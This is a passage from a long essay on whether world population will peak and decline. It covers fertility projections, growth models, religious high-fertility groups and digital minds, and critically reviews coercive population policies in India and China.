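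Recent birth records favour the lower figure. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. According to Thompson, the UN expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. For the world population to peak at 9 billion, though, average fertility still has to fall well below replacement within the next few decades, including in much of Africa. Even if women had exactly enough children for replacement, momentum would take the population to about 9.6 billion by 2054.

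Part of the present decline may be temporary. The total fertility rate combines the birth rates of women of all ages in a single year, so it falls when women postpone having children, even if they eventually have as many. If women have 1.7 children over their lives, but their average age at childbirth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the measured rate is about 1.5. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound when postponement ends. They guess that fertility will then stay near 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

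These forecasts are extrapolations, like the curve that predicted an infinite population for November 2026, and the trends behind them may also change. The forecast of a peak is more reliable than either date, because growth would end this century even under the UN's higher central projection.

### From too many people to too few

For the coming century, these projections remove the main reason for imposing limits on births. Technology has to support another one or two billion people before the population stops growing. Feeding 10.3 billion people instead of 8.3 billion on the same diet requires about a quarter more food. Yields would increase that much in about 15 years if they rose by 1.5% a year, as those of the main American crops have. Richer diets and carbon dioxide remain problems, but population growth will add less to them each decade.

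This outcome also supports the limits side, because growth is ending through fewer births rather than through technology that feeds ever more people. Condorcet and Godwin both hoped for something like this. But small families do not necessarily stabilize the population. With thirty years between generations, a fertility rate of f changes the population by about ln(f/2.1)/30 a year once population momentum has run out. The table starts from a peak of 9 billion.

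| Children per woman | Yearly decline | Time to halve | Years to reach 2.5 billion | Years to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 135 | 250 | 875 |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 62 | 115 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 37 | 70 | 240 |

The second-to-last column uses the population that Bradshaw and colleagues consider sustainable. At 1.5 children per woman, the world would reach that level without compulsion after little more than a century of steady decline, but the population would keep falling unless people began to have larger families again.

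Economists at the University of Texas at Austin have projected such scenarios much further into the future than the UN does. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) finds that if fertility stays below replacement, the period with more than two billion people alive will last only about 400 years. In that case, four fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born. Geruso and Spears (2023) estimate that about 120 billion people have been born so far, and that if the whole world had American fertility rates, fewer than 30 billion more would be born.

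In their book *After the Spike* (2025), Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue against welcoming this decline. They expect it to do little for the climate, because the population will not be much smaller during the decades when people must cut emissions. Like Simon, they think that more people discover more, and they add that a large population shares the fixed cost of products such as new medicines. They want the population to level off without anyone forcing women to have children or not to have them, but they have no proven way to bring this about. According to the book, no country whose women averaged fewer than 1.9 births over their lives has since returned to replacement. Singapore has set aside almost S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood this financial year, but Aris reports that its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

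### Charles Jones's empty planet

The technology side has more to lose from a long decline, since it relies on people to invent things. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what would happen. He used the equation from his adjustment to Kremer's model, in which more people find more ideas but ideas become harder to find. If the population shrinks by a constant percentage n each year, technology never rises above

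A₀ · (1 + b·s/n)^(1/b)

where A₀ is its present level, s is its present growth rate and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Technology has a ceiling because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, all future research adds up to what today's population could do in 100 years. The table sets today's technology at 1, s at 1.5% and b at 3. The values of s and b are close to the American figures of Bloom and colleagues.

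| Years from now | Population shrinks 1% a year | Population stays constant | Population grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 46 |

In the shrinking world, technology never quite reaches 1.8 times its present level, so people are still nearly twice as productive as now, but fewer than 400,000 of them are left after 1,000 years. Jones calls this outcome, in which living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes, the Empty Planet, after a book of that name. He contrasts it with an Expanding Cosmos, in which population and living standards both grow exponentially. That cannot go on for long either, because it requires about 180 trillion people by year 1,000, as the last column shows. A constant population avoids both problems. In the model, its technology improves more and more slowly but has no ceiling.

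In another version of the model, parents choose how many children to have. They do not consider the ideas their children may give to everyone else, so they have too few children for the good of society. A government could correct this by helping parents, but if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on leads to the Empty Planet.

This result assumes that research needs people. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that AI could change their forecasts. In Jones's model, AI would remove the ceiling if it could take over finding new ideas. Even without such AI, a country can delay stagnation by educating more of its people and moving more of them into research. Neither Jones nor the Texas economists expect progress to stop soon.

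### Evidence from seventy years of falling birth rates

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026). They compared countries, and regions of the United States, whose birth rates had fallen by different amounts since 1950. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, countries with one fewer birth a year per hundred people had about 22% more output per working-age adult after forty years, and 29% more after sixty. This made up for having fewer workers, so total output was no lower.

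The main reason seems to be that firms replace scarce workers with machines. Countries with lower birth rates moved their exports towards high-tech industries, and American regions with lower birth rates produced a larger share of patents for automation and information technology. Acemoglu and his colleagues found no evidence for some other explanations, such as more women going out to work or parents and schools spending more on each child.

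They also examined whether firms were responding to a smaller population or an older one. In the Second World War, most military deaths were of young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Countries with more military deaths later had higher output per person, and countries with more civilian deaths had lower output per person. The researchers conclude that a shortage of young workers encourages firms to automate. A smaller population alone has no such benefit, and the result for civilian deaths fits the view of Simon and Jones that fewer people means less prosperity. However, many of the countries that lost the most civilians had also been invaded and had cities destroyed, which could have made them poorer regardless of the change in population.

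This is good evidence that an ageing country need not become poor in the next few decades. It is weaker evidence against Jones, whose argument is about the world's supply of ideas. A country with few births can use inventions from everywhere else, so a comparison between countries cannot show what happens when they all shrink together. World population more than tripled during the seventy years of the study, and the number of researchers grew even faster. Future declines will also be larger. China's working-age population could fall from a peak of one billion to about 300 million by 2100.

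### Longer lives

If medicine greatly slowed ageing, fewer people would die each year, and population might start growing again even with small families. The philosopher More, who favours extending life indefinitely, argues much as Bostrom does that growth depends far more on how many children people have than on how long they live. In his example, people in one country live to 40 and have five children per family, while people in another live to 90 and have four. The first country's population grows faster in the long run because each generation is a larger multiple of the one before.

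Even if nobody ever died, the population would approach a limit if each generation were half the size of the last, as when every couple has one child. About 130 million babies are born each year, so the next thirty years' births would make a generation of roughly 4 billion. Later generations of 2 billion, 1 billion and so on would add at most another 4 billion. Including the 8.3 billion people alive now, the total would approach a limit of about 16.3 billion. The table shows the results for other family sizes, also starting with a generation of 4 billion.

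| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Population if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.50 | approaches 16 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | approaches 22 billion |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | approaches 50 billion |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | gains 4 billion every 30 years, without limit |
| 2.8 | 1.33 | grows exponentially, by about 1% a year |

If no one died, the final population would be everyone alive now plus everyone still to be born. Geruso and Spears estimate that at American fertility rates, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born, so the population would never exceed about 38 billion.

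At replacement fertility, the population would grow linearly, by the same number of people each year. It would reach a trillion in about 7,500 years, compared with about 480 years at 1% annual growth. Linear growth would eventually fill the Earth, but settlers in space could expand their territory faster, in proportion to the cube of time, so the speed of light would not leave each person with less and less room.

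More realistic simulations also give small increases. In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected Sweden's population over the century from 2005, with birth rates unchanged at about 1.8 children per woman. In their most radical case, people stopped ageing at 60, so a 120-year-old was no more likely to die in a given year than a 60-year-old. The population rose by only 22%, from 9.1 million to 11 million. It could even fall if some people refused the anti-ageing treatment.

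If all deaths stopped today, the world's population would grow by about 1.7% a year, because there are about 1.7 births a year per hundred people. That is twice as fast as now but still below the peak of the 1960s. A country with a higher birth rate would grow faster at first. More cites a similar calculation by the demographer S. J. Olshansky, who found that if Americans became immortal at once, the US population would grow more slowly than it did during the baby boom after the Second World War.

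More's argument assumes that people who live longer will not have more children. He expects that if treatments extend women's fertile years, women will have children later, which would slow growth. But someone who is still fertile at 90 could start a second family. If women who would otherwise have had 1.8 children had another 0.4 on average in later life, fertility would exceed replacement and the population would grow exponentially. Fertility could also rise without longer lives, if people from large families tend to have large families themselves.

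## Whether large families or copied minds could restart growth

The world's average fertility can fall below replacement while some groups keep growing quickly. Those groups make up a larger share of parents in each generation, so the average may eventually rise again. The population decline that demographers expect after this century's peak would then be temporary.

Suppose that a group makes up 0.1% of the world's population and grows by 3% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 3.5% a year, so the group becomes half of the total after

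t = ln(999) / (0.03 + 0.005) ≈ 197 years

The table starts from today's 8.3 billion people.

| Years from now | Fast-growing group (billions) | Everyone else (billions) | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 8.3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 5.0 | 3% |
| 150 | 0.75 | 3.9 | 16% |
| 200 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 250 | 15 | 2.4 | 86% |
| 300 | 67 | 1.8 | 97% |

World population falls for almost 150 years, to about 4.7 billion, and then passes its present level within another 70 years. The group's starting size matters little, because a group a tenth as large would need only 66 more years to become half of the world's population.

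The example assumes that the group's children stay in it and that its fertility does not fall. If a third of each generation left and had families as small as the majority's, the group would grow by only about 1.4% a year and would need more than 450 years to catch up.

### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group who farm and travel with horses, come close to the example. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), about 421,200 Amish live in North America, equal to roughly 0.12% of the US population. Their number has risen by 32% since 2017, or 3.1% a year. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of them join the church as adults. If 4.25 of a couple's five children stay, each generation is about 2.1 times as large as the last. With 25 years between generations, that gives growth of 3% a year.

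Amish population growth has been slowing, however. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a population of about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, an average increase of 4.3% a year. The latest yearly increase was about 2.5%, although these figures are estimates and a single year may be unusual.

Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a larger group with even larger families. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) counts 1.31 million of them, growing by 3.45% a year after allowing for the 13.5% of young people who leave and the few who join. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, the lowest in forty years. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counts 1.45 million and puts growth at 4.2%, but also finds that fertility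 fell from 7.5 children in 2003–05 to 6.5 in 2021–23. Regev and Miletzky attribute the decline to the cost of living and to women taking more demanding jobs.

This greatly affects forecasts. Israel's statistics bureau expected Haredim to be 32% of the population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky expect 23% if fertility stays at 6.2, and 18% if it averages 5. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects that Haredi women will have only 4.3 children by the end of the 2030s. If 13.5% of those children left, about 3.7 per woman would still remain, far above replacement level.

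Other groups have changed more. American Mormons had 3.31 children per woman in 1981, when the national average was 1.81, but their families have since shrunk, as Religion News Service's *The Incredible Shrinking Mormon American Family* (2019) describes. The Hutterites, who farm communally in North America, once averaged more than ten children, and demographers used them as the standard for fertility without birth control. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 483 Hutterite colonies in 2009 and 544 listed in a 2024 directory. Unless colonies have become larger, the Hutterite population grew by only 0.8% a year.

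These declines do not refute the argument, since it needs only one group to keep having large families. But that group would have to do so while growing from a tiny minority into half the population, which would greatly change its circumstances. The *Retrospective* suggests that Amish life may select for people who conform, rather than for people who want many children whatever their situation. If farmland became too expensive, a conforming community might switch to small families together. Haredi families rely partly on state support for men who study religious texts full-time, and they pay about a third as much in income tax and social insurance as other households. This support would be much harder to fund if most taxpayers were Haredim.

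### Heritable fertility

Selection can also work without separate communities, if people who want many children tend to pass on that wish. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the United Nations' method of projecting population. Heritability here means the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genetic differences between people. Studies of twins, adopted children and families in modern populations mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before the demographic transition and as high as 0.5 during it. It may have risen because contraception lets people's preferences affect how many children they have.

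The calculation relies on the fact that most children come from larger-than-average families. If half of women have one child and half have three, the average is two. But three quarters of the children grow up in families of three, so the average child's family has 2.5. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how fast a trait will change:

change in fertility per generation = h² · (θ − f)

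Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the number of children in the average child's family, and h² is heritability, which Collins and Page set at 0.3. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. θ is then always one more than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 children every thirty years, whatever its level.

By 2100, this raises European fertility to 2.46 children per woman, compared with 1.83 under the UN's method. World fertility is 2.21 instead of 1.82. World population is 12.4 billion and still growing, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's method. Collins and Page put the chance that world population stabilises this century below 5%.

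Fertility has not followed this projection. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, world fertility is already lower than Collins and Page expected it to be at the end of the century. Much of the error comes from poorer countries, for which they used the UN's method. But fertility has also fallen in Europe and North America, where their equation predicted a rise.

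Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could delay the recovery. They discuss a model by Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit preferences from their parents but copy lifestyles from others. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly, and the people who resist it then multiply until fertility recovers. If new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, fertility can stay low. So selection may already be raising fertility, but too weakly to offset changes in work, schooling and entertainment.

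### How many children must stay

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a paper whose authors include Geruso and Spears, worked out when selection fails. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in a high-fertility group, and p the share of those daughters who go on to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

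p · F > 1

Even if a high-fertility group attracts recruits, it may not stop the population from shrinking. In the paper's example, women in the group have an average of 1.2 daughters and other women have 0.33. The group keeps 80% of its daughters and attracts a quarter of everyone else's. Mothers from large families still tend to have large families, but the whole population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

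The Amish are far from this limit. With about 2.5 daughters per woman and 85% staying, p · F is about 2.1. At present rates of leaving, the Amish would stop growing only if their fertility fell below about 2.5 children per woman, and the Haredim only if theirs fell below about 2.4.

Arenberg and colleagues therefore rely more on evidence that fertility falls in high-fertility groups too. They examined 48 mostly poor countries and found declines in all but two. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, fertility had fallen in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s.

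This evidence is strong for large populations that share schools, jobs and media with everyone else, but weaker for small communities that deliberately avoid doing so. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Robin Hanson argues that a group must be both fertile and insular to keep growing, because otherwise too many of its young people leave.

### Hanson's return to subsistence

Hanson had made a much longer-term forecast in *Future Fertility* (2009), covering a thousand to a million years in a world without strong central coordination. He argued that if enough people remain free to choose how many children to have, and pay close to the real cost of raising them, selection will eventually produce a large group whose population tends to double at least once a century. That takes growth of only 0.7% a year, or about 2.6 children per woman. He had concluded from his count of atoms that the economy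 cannot keep doubling that often, so he argued that income per person must eventually fall, with subsistence as the only firm lower limit.

In his reply on Econlib, Bryan Caplan largely agreed about biological people but thought the outcome less grim than it sounds. A family with fewer children can leave each of them more money, and can invest it in land and other assets that gain value as population grows. Its descendants would become a smaller share of humanity but wouldn't die out as long as they at least replaced themselves. Caplan also expected people at subsistence to have excellent entertainment, art and science. Children would be expensive, so anyone willing to have one fewer could buy a lot of other things.

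Several readers objected. One pointed out that once the total population stops growing, a family that makes up an ever smaller share of it must be shrinking. Another expected the poor majority to demand some of the family's wealth. The second objection is more serious, because a family with enough property could maintain its numbers after growth stops, but only if its neighbours respected that property.

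Nick Szabo suggested that culture might keep changing faster than genes, so that each time people evolved to want more children under current conditions, new conditions would reduce births again. But he noted that cultural practices that encourage large families may outcompete others, and that minds running on computers might evolve as fast as culture.

In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, the computer engineer Wei Dai listed six ways Hanson's forecast could fail. Most of the objections in the table are Hanson's.

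| Way to stay above subsistence | How it would work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| World government | One power limits births everywhere | The forecast assumes that no such power exists |
| Strong defences | Nations or families limit their own numbers and keep others out | They may stay rich while the typical person elsewhere is poor |
| Machines instead of people | Nations that raise too many people and build too few machines lose power | Hanson thinks this misunderstands the economics of growth |
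| Unlimited growth | Unknown physics, or the nature of value, allows endless growth | Known physics suggests a limit |
| Competing ideas | People put their effort into spreading ideas instead of having children | Having children can be a good way to spread ideas |
| Repeated disasters | Disease, war or natural catastrophes keep numbers down | Many people die early, as Malthus feared |

Dai argued more broadly that a forecast so far ahead can fail in ways nobody has thought of. Hanson replied that he was giving his best estimate, not claiming certainty. He added that his forecast was about median income, so it would allow a rich minority. A reader compared society to the human body, whose cells could all keep dividing but mostly stop when signaled to, while the immune system destroys many of those that do not.

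Hanson has since become more doubtful that selection will act soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he finds it suspicious that selection should reverse the decline now when it did not reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. A researcher who co-wrote the 2018 study replied that anyone who expects a lasting decline must explain how culture can keep offsetting a pressure that builds up in every generation. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects several centuries of economic decline to begin in about forty years, and population to recover later through groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews.

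### Minds that can copy themselves

Digital minds could restart population growth much sooner than large families could, because a copied mind needs no childhood. In the Transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom imagines that some people may give up their bodies and live as patterns of information on computer networks. He warns that they could copy themselves so fast that resources would run short unless someone regulated their reproduction.

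Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that the number of digital minds depends on how quickly people can build computers to run them. As long as a mind earns more than its computer costs, someone can profit by making another. Wages then fall towards the cost of running a mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

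The table compares several growth rates. The last row uses Hanson's suggestion that the economy may one day double every week or two.

| Population | Time to double | Time to grow from one million to ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| World population at 1% a year | 69 years | 920 years |
| World population at its fastest, 2.1% | 33 years | 440 years |
| Haredim at 3.45% | 20 years | 270 years |
| Digital minds, if computing capacity doubles every two years | 2 years | 27 years |
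| Digital minds, if computing capacity doubles every fifteen days | 15 days | 200 days |

In Kremer's model, incomes rose because population was slow to catch up with inventions, but digital minds could multiply as fast as factories built computers to run them. Their incomes could therefore fall to subsistence while most of the solar system's matter and energy was still unused.

Selection would also work better on copies than on families, because a child only partly resembles its parents, while an exact copy starts with all of the original's preferences. If a million digital minds refuse to copy themselves and one is willing, that one can make any number of equally willing copies. Copies may later become unwilling, but an owner who wanted more workers could copy the original version again.

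This outcome depends on who controls the computers. If minds need the computer owners' permission to run, the owners may prefer to use the capacity for something else. Dai mentions a scenario from Shulman in which specialised AI systems without feelings do most of the work. The economy could then grow very quickly without adding anyone whose share of income mattered, and people who owned part of it could remain rich.

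### Who reaches the frontier

Selection could also affect interstellar settlers. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considers a wave of colonists who arrive at a star, build up resources and launch more ships. He assumes that colonies differ in how they behave and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so the first to arrive keeps it.

Suppose a colony can build 1,000 ships and one in a hundred survives the journey, so it founds ten new colonies on average. Another colony could leave earlier or fly faster, launch fewer ships, lose more of them and still found two. Its descendants would claim the empty systems first. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until the colonies at the front launched so few ships and lost so many that each founded only one successor on average. Hanson writes that "great growth at oases is matched by great death between oases",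 where an oasis is a place with useful resources, such as a star.

Colonists who spent their resources on comfort, or stayed to develop a system fully, would fall behind. Those left at a star after most ships had gone would usually want to leave as soon as they could. Hanson's model predicts that the wave of colonists would leave behind large regions with few inhabitants and plenty of unused resources. He suggests this could explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

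The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that selection would work the other way. He thought the great distances between stars would force every civilisation to face limits to growth, and only those that gave up material expansion would survive. Newman and Sagan similarly expected aggressive societies to destroy themselves before they could spread. Hanson's argument requires only a few expansionists to survive, since restrained societies leave the frontier open to them. But it also requires colonists to remain independent over many generations of travel, and it would fail if earlier settlers could reserve and defend empty systems.

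## How population limits work and what they have cost

Voluntary restraint may not last if some groups keep having large families after others stop. The biologist Garrett Hardin wanted compulsory limits partly for this reason. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he argued that the population problem has "no technical solution", meaning that advances in natural science cannot solve it unless people also change their values. A finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must end, but he did not believe it would end at a comfortable level if each couple decided for itself how many children to have.

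### Hardin's commons

Hardin imagines a pasture that anyone may use. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. If an extra cow earns its owner $100 and does $300 worth of damage to a pasture that 100 herdsmen share, the owner's share of the damage is only $3, so he adds the cow. The others reason the same way and keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

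Hardin thought that parents in a welfare state were in a similar position, because they have the children they want while everyone shares the cost of supporting them. If each family had to live on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, he saw no reason for the public to interfere in family size. But he thought a society that refuses to let children starve could not also let parents decide how many to have.

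Hardin rejected appeals to conscience because only conscientious people would respond by having fewer children. Conscientiousness, whether passed on through genes or upbringing, would then become rarer with each generation. He took this argument from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, who thought the change might take hundreds of generations. Hardin instead proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. He counted taxes as coercion, along with parking meters, which let drivers stay as long as they like but make long stays expensive. He admitted that the officials in charge would be prone to corruption, and left open who would watch them.

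The most obvious objection is that birth rates fell without coercion in most of the world. Hardin wrote in 1968 that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time. Japan, Italy and Germany now have more deaths than births each year, and none of them limits family size.

Hardin's comparison with the pasture also leaves out what parents give up to raise children. An extra cow is nearly pure profit for its owner, while an extra child takes years of care, a larger home and often part of a parent's wages. Other people can gain from the child, because more workers share the public debt and, as in Charles Jones's model, a larger population produces more new ideas. Whether an additional birth harms or benefits other people therefore depends on how scarce resources are.

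The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a pasture often avoid ruining it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. This is agreed coercion, much as Hardin recommended, but it does not limit how many children people have.

In *The Feast of Malthus*, Hardin (1998) replied to those who expected family planning to be enough that even if every woman has exactly as many children as she wants, nothing ensures that the average will be 2.1. He was right, although he expected the average to be too high, and it now seems to be slightly too low.

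### Clinics, taxes, licences and quotas

Governments have several ways to influence the number of births, which differ in how much they leave to the couple.

| Instrument | What the government controls | Whether it can hold the total steady |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception and schooling | The services on offer | Only if couples happen to want about two children |
| Taxes and payments | The cost of a child | Only if the government keeps adjusting the rates |
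| Tradable licences | The total number of births | Yes, if it can enforce them |
| Quotas | The most children each couple may have | It can prevent growth, if it can enforce them |

Schooling lowers fertility even when that is not its purpose. Nigeria introduced free primary education in 1976. In 2008 the economists Una Osili and Bridget Long estimated that each extra year of school led a woman to have 0.26 fewer children before age 25, though some women may have had those children later.

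Singapore tried penalties in the 1970s. It charged mothers more for each successive delivery, cut their paid maternity leave and gave large families lower priority for popular schools. Fertility fell from about 3.1 children per woman in 1970 to 1.8 in 1977. But it had already fallen from 4.7 in the five years before 1970, so the penalties probably caused only part of the later decline.

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable birth licences in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Each girl would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population constant. Each certificate would cover a tenth of a child, so a woman would need ten for each birth. A woman with 22 certificates who wanted three children would have to buy eight more, perhaps from someone who wanted only one and had twelve to spare.

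The main advantage of licences over a tax is that they fix the total number of births. If selection makes people who want large families more common, a tax that once held births steady will no longer be high enough. Under Boulding's scheme, the price of a certificate would rise by itself until demand matched the supply, so the number of births would not increase.

De la Croix and Gosseries (2009), in *Population policy through tradable procreation entitlements*, find that whether licences favour the rich or the poor depends on their price. Cheap licences benefit the rich, because poor couples who want many children buy them from rich couples who want few. Sufficiently expensive licences benefit the poor, who have more to gain by selling. Gadoury-Sansfaçon, in *A Critique of Negotiable Reproductive Rights as a Population Control Measure*, objects that such a market would deepen economic and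 social injustice and open the way to eugenics. A poor woman who sells her licences because she needs the money has not chosen a small family as freely as a rich woman has.

Under Boulding's scheme, the state must also decide what to do when a woman becomes pregnant without enough certificates. It can fine her, which may impoverish the child, or force her to have an abortion. It faces the same choice under quotas.

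### The Matlab trial

The best evidence on voluntary family planning comes from Matlab, a poor and religiously conservative rural area of Bangladesh. In 1977 a research centre there began sending health workers to married women's homes to offer a choice of contraceptives. Matlab had 149 villages and about 180,000 people, according to PRB's *Family Planning and Family Well-Being*. About half of them lived in the programme area, and the rest had only ordinary government services until 1989, when similar programmes reached the whole country.

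*Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,820 women from both areas until 2012. The last column adjusts for other differences between the two groups.

| Women born | Births per woman, programme area | Births per woman, comparison area | Reduction due to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 6.66 | 7.20 | 0.52 |
| 1950–1961 | 4.95 | 5.72 | 0.67 |
| 1962–1973 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 0.50 |

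The programme reduced births, but births per woman in the comparison area also fell by almost three from the oldest group to the youngest, several times the programme's effect. Better contraception sped up a decline that was happening anyway. Even in the programme area, the youngest women had far more children than they needed to replace themselves. Fertility in Bangladesh has since fallen to a little above two births per woman.

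The researchers used neighbouring blocks instead of choosing the programme villages at random, so that the services would not spread into the comparison area. The two areas were similar beforehand, so the estimate is still fairly reliable.

The programme had other benefits, at least at first. Joshi and Schultz (2013), in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, found lower child mortality and better health among women in the programme villages, where fertility had fallen by about 17%. But Barham and colleagues found no lasting gain in the women's health or finances by 2012. The women's overall health was slightly worse, partly because more of those born in the 1950s had become overweight.

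### India's sterilisation drive

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her government set sterilisation targets for the states. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives the results from the Shah Commission, an official inquiry held after she lost power.

| Year | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
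| 1975–76 | 2.49 million | 2.62 million |
| 1976–77 | 4.26 million | 8.13 million |

In 1976–77 Madhya Pradesh carried out almost four times as many sterilisations as the government had asked for, and Delhi almost five times as many. In September 1976 alone, doctors in India sterilised 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to The Luminary, a magazine at Lancaster University.

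The official figures do not separate forced operations from voluntary ones. But The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) quotes a woman from Aligarh who remembered men hiding in fields and wells when officials came, and a worker who agreed to the operation to keep his job. The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

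The drive had little effect on India's population. Doctors performed 10.8 million sterilisations in the two years. Even if each one prevented two births, a generous assumption because many patients already had several children, they would have prevented just over 21 million births, roughly as many as India had in a single year. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and fewer than a million people had the operation in the following year. Fertility has since fallen from about five children per woman to below two, mostly through voluntary decisions, although the government kept targets for particular methods of contraception until 1996.

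### China's one-child policy

China's compulsory limits began before the one-child policy, when the government launched its "later, longer, fewer" campaign in the early 1970s. The campaign demanded later marriage, at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, describe officials who kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to about 2.75 at the end of the decade, so at least 70% of the decline up to 2015 happened before the one-child policy.

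China's government nevertheless tightened the limit to one child in 1979–80. The scientific case for this limit came from a group led by Song Jian, a rocket scientist influenced by *The Limits to Growth*. The group calculated that the country's ideal population a century later would be 700 million or fewer.

Enforcement of China's one-child policy was harshest in 1983, when doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Many rural families resisted, and from 1984 the government increasingly let them have a second child if the first was a girl. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) reports that parents who broke the rules could lose 10% to 20% of their wages for between 3 and 14 years, and that state schools might refuse the extra child. Local officials could lose their jobs if they missed their birth targets,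 which gave them a strong reason to use force. As late as 2012, officials forced Feng Jianmei to abort a seven-month pregnancy.

The policy also made many parents more determined to have a son as their only child, and some aborted girls. In 2025, 111.5 boys were still born for every 100 girls, according to Yicai's *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026). The normal range is 103 to 107.

Chinese officials have often claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure began as an estimate of 338 million for all the birth limits between 1970 and 1998. Government researchers made that estimate by extending the linear trend in China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, which put the 1998 rate at 28.4 per thousand people. The actual rate was about 16. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits. Those countries' average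 had fallen to 22 by 1998, and using it in place of the projected rate removes about half of the 1998 gap.

*The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind 2017) uses the same 16 countries to calculate how many more people China would have had by 2015 if its fertility had followed theirs. The result is larger than the official claim, partly because it includes the children those extra people would have had.

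| Estimate | Basis of comparison | All limits since the early 1970s | One-child limits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government researchers | Straight line from 1950–1970 | 338 million births by 1998 | No separate estimate |
| Goodkind | 16 countries | 520 million people by 2015 | 400 million people |
| Goodkind | Vietnam | 360 million people by 2015 | No separate estimate |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | Weighted mixtures of countries | 85 million people by 1979 | No significant effect |

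Gietel-Basten and colleagues built a statistical "synthetic China" from the countries that most resembled the real one before each policy began. Without a one-child rule, fertility in the synthetic China fell about as far after 1979 as it did in the real one. Goodkind (2019) replied in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* that South Korea, which was much richer than China and developing exceptionally fast, made up three quarters of the synthetic China. He also doubted that the policy had no effect, given that doctors sterilised nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s.

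Goodkind's own figure for the one-child limits depends on an equally doubtful assumption, that without them fertility would have rebounded from 2.8 to 4 children per woman. He reasons that couples would have had the children they had postponed, and that farming families again needed children to support them in old age. Some rebound is plausible, but few countries have had one so large.

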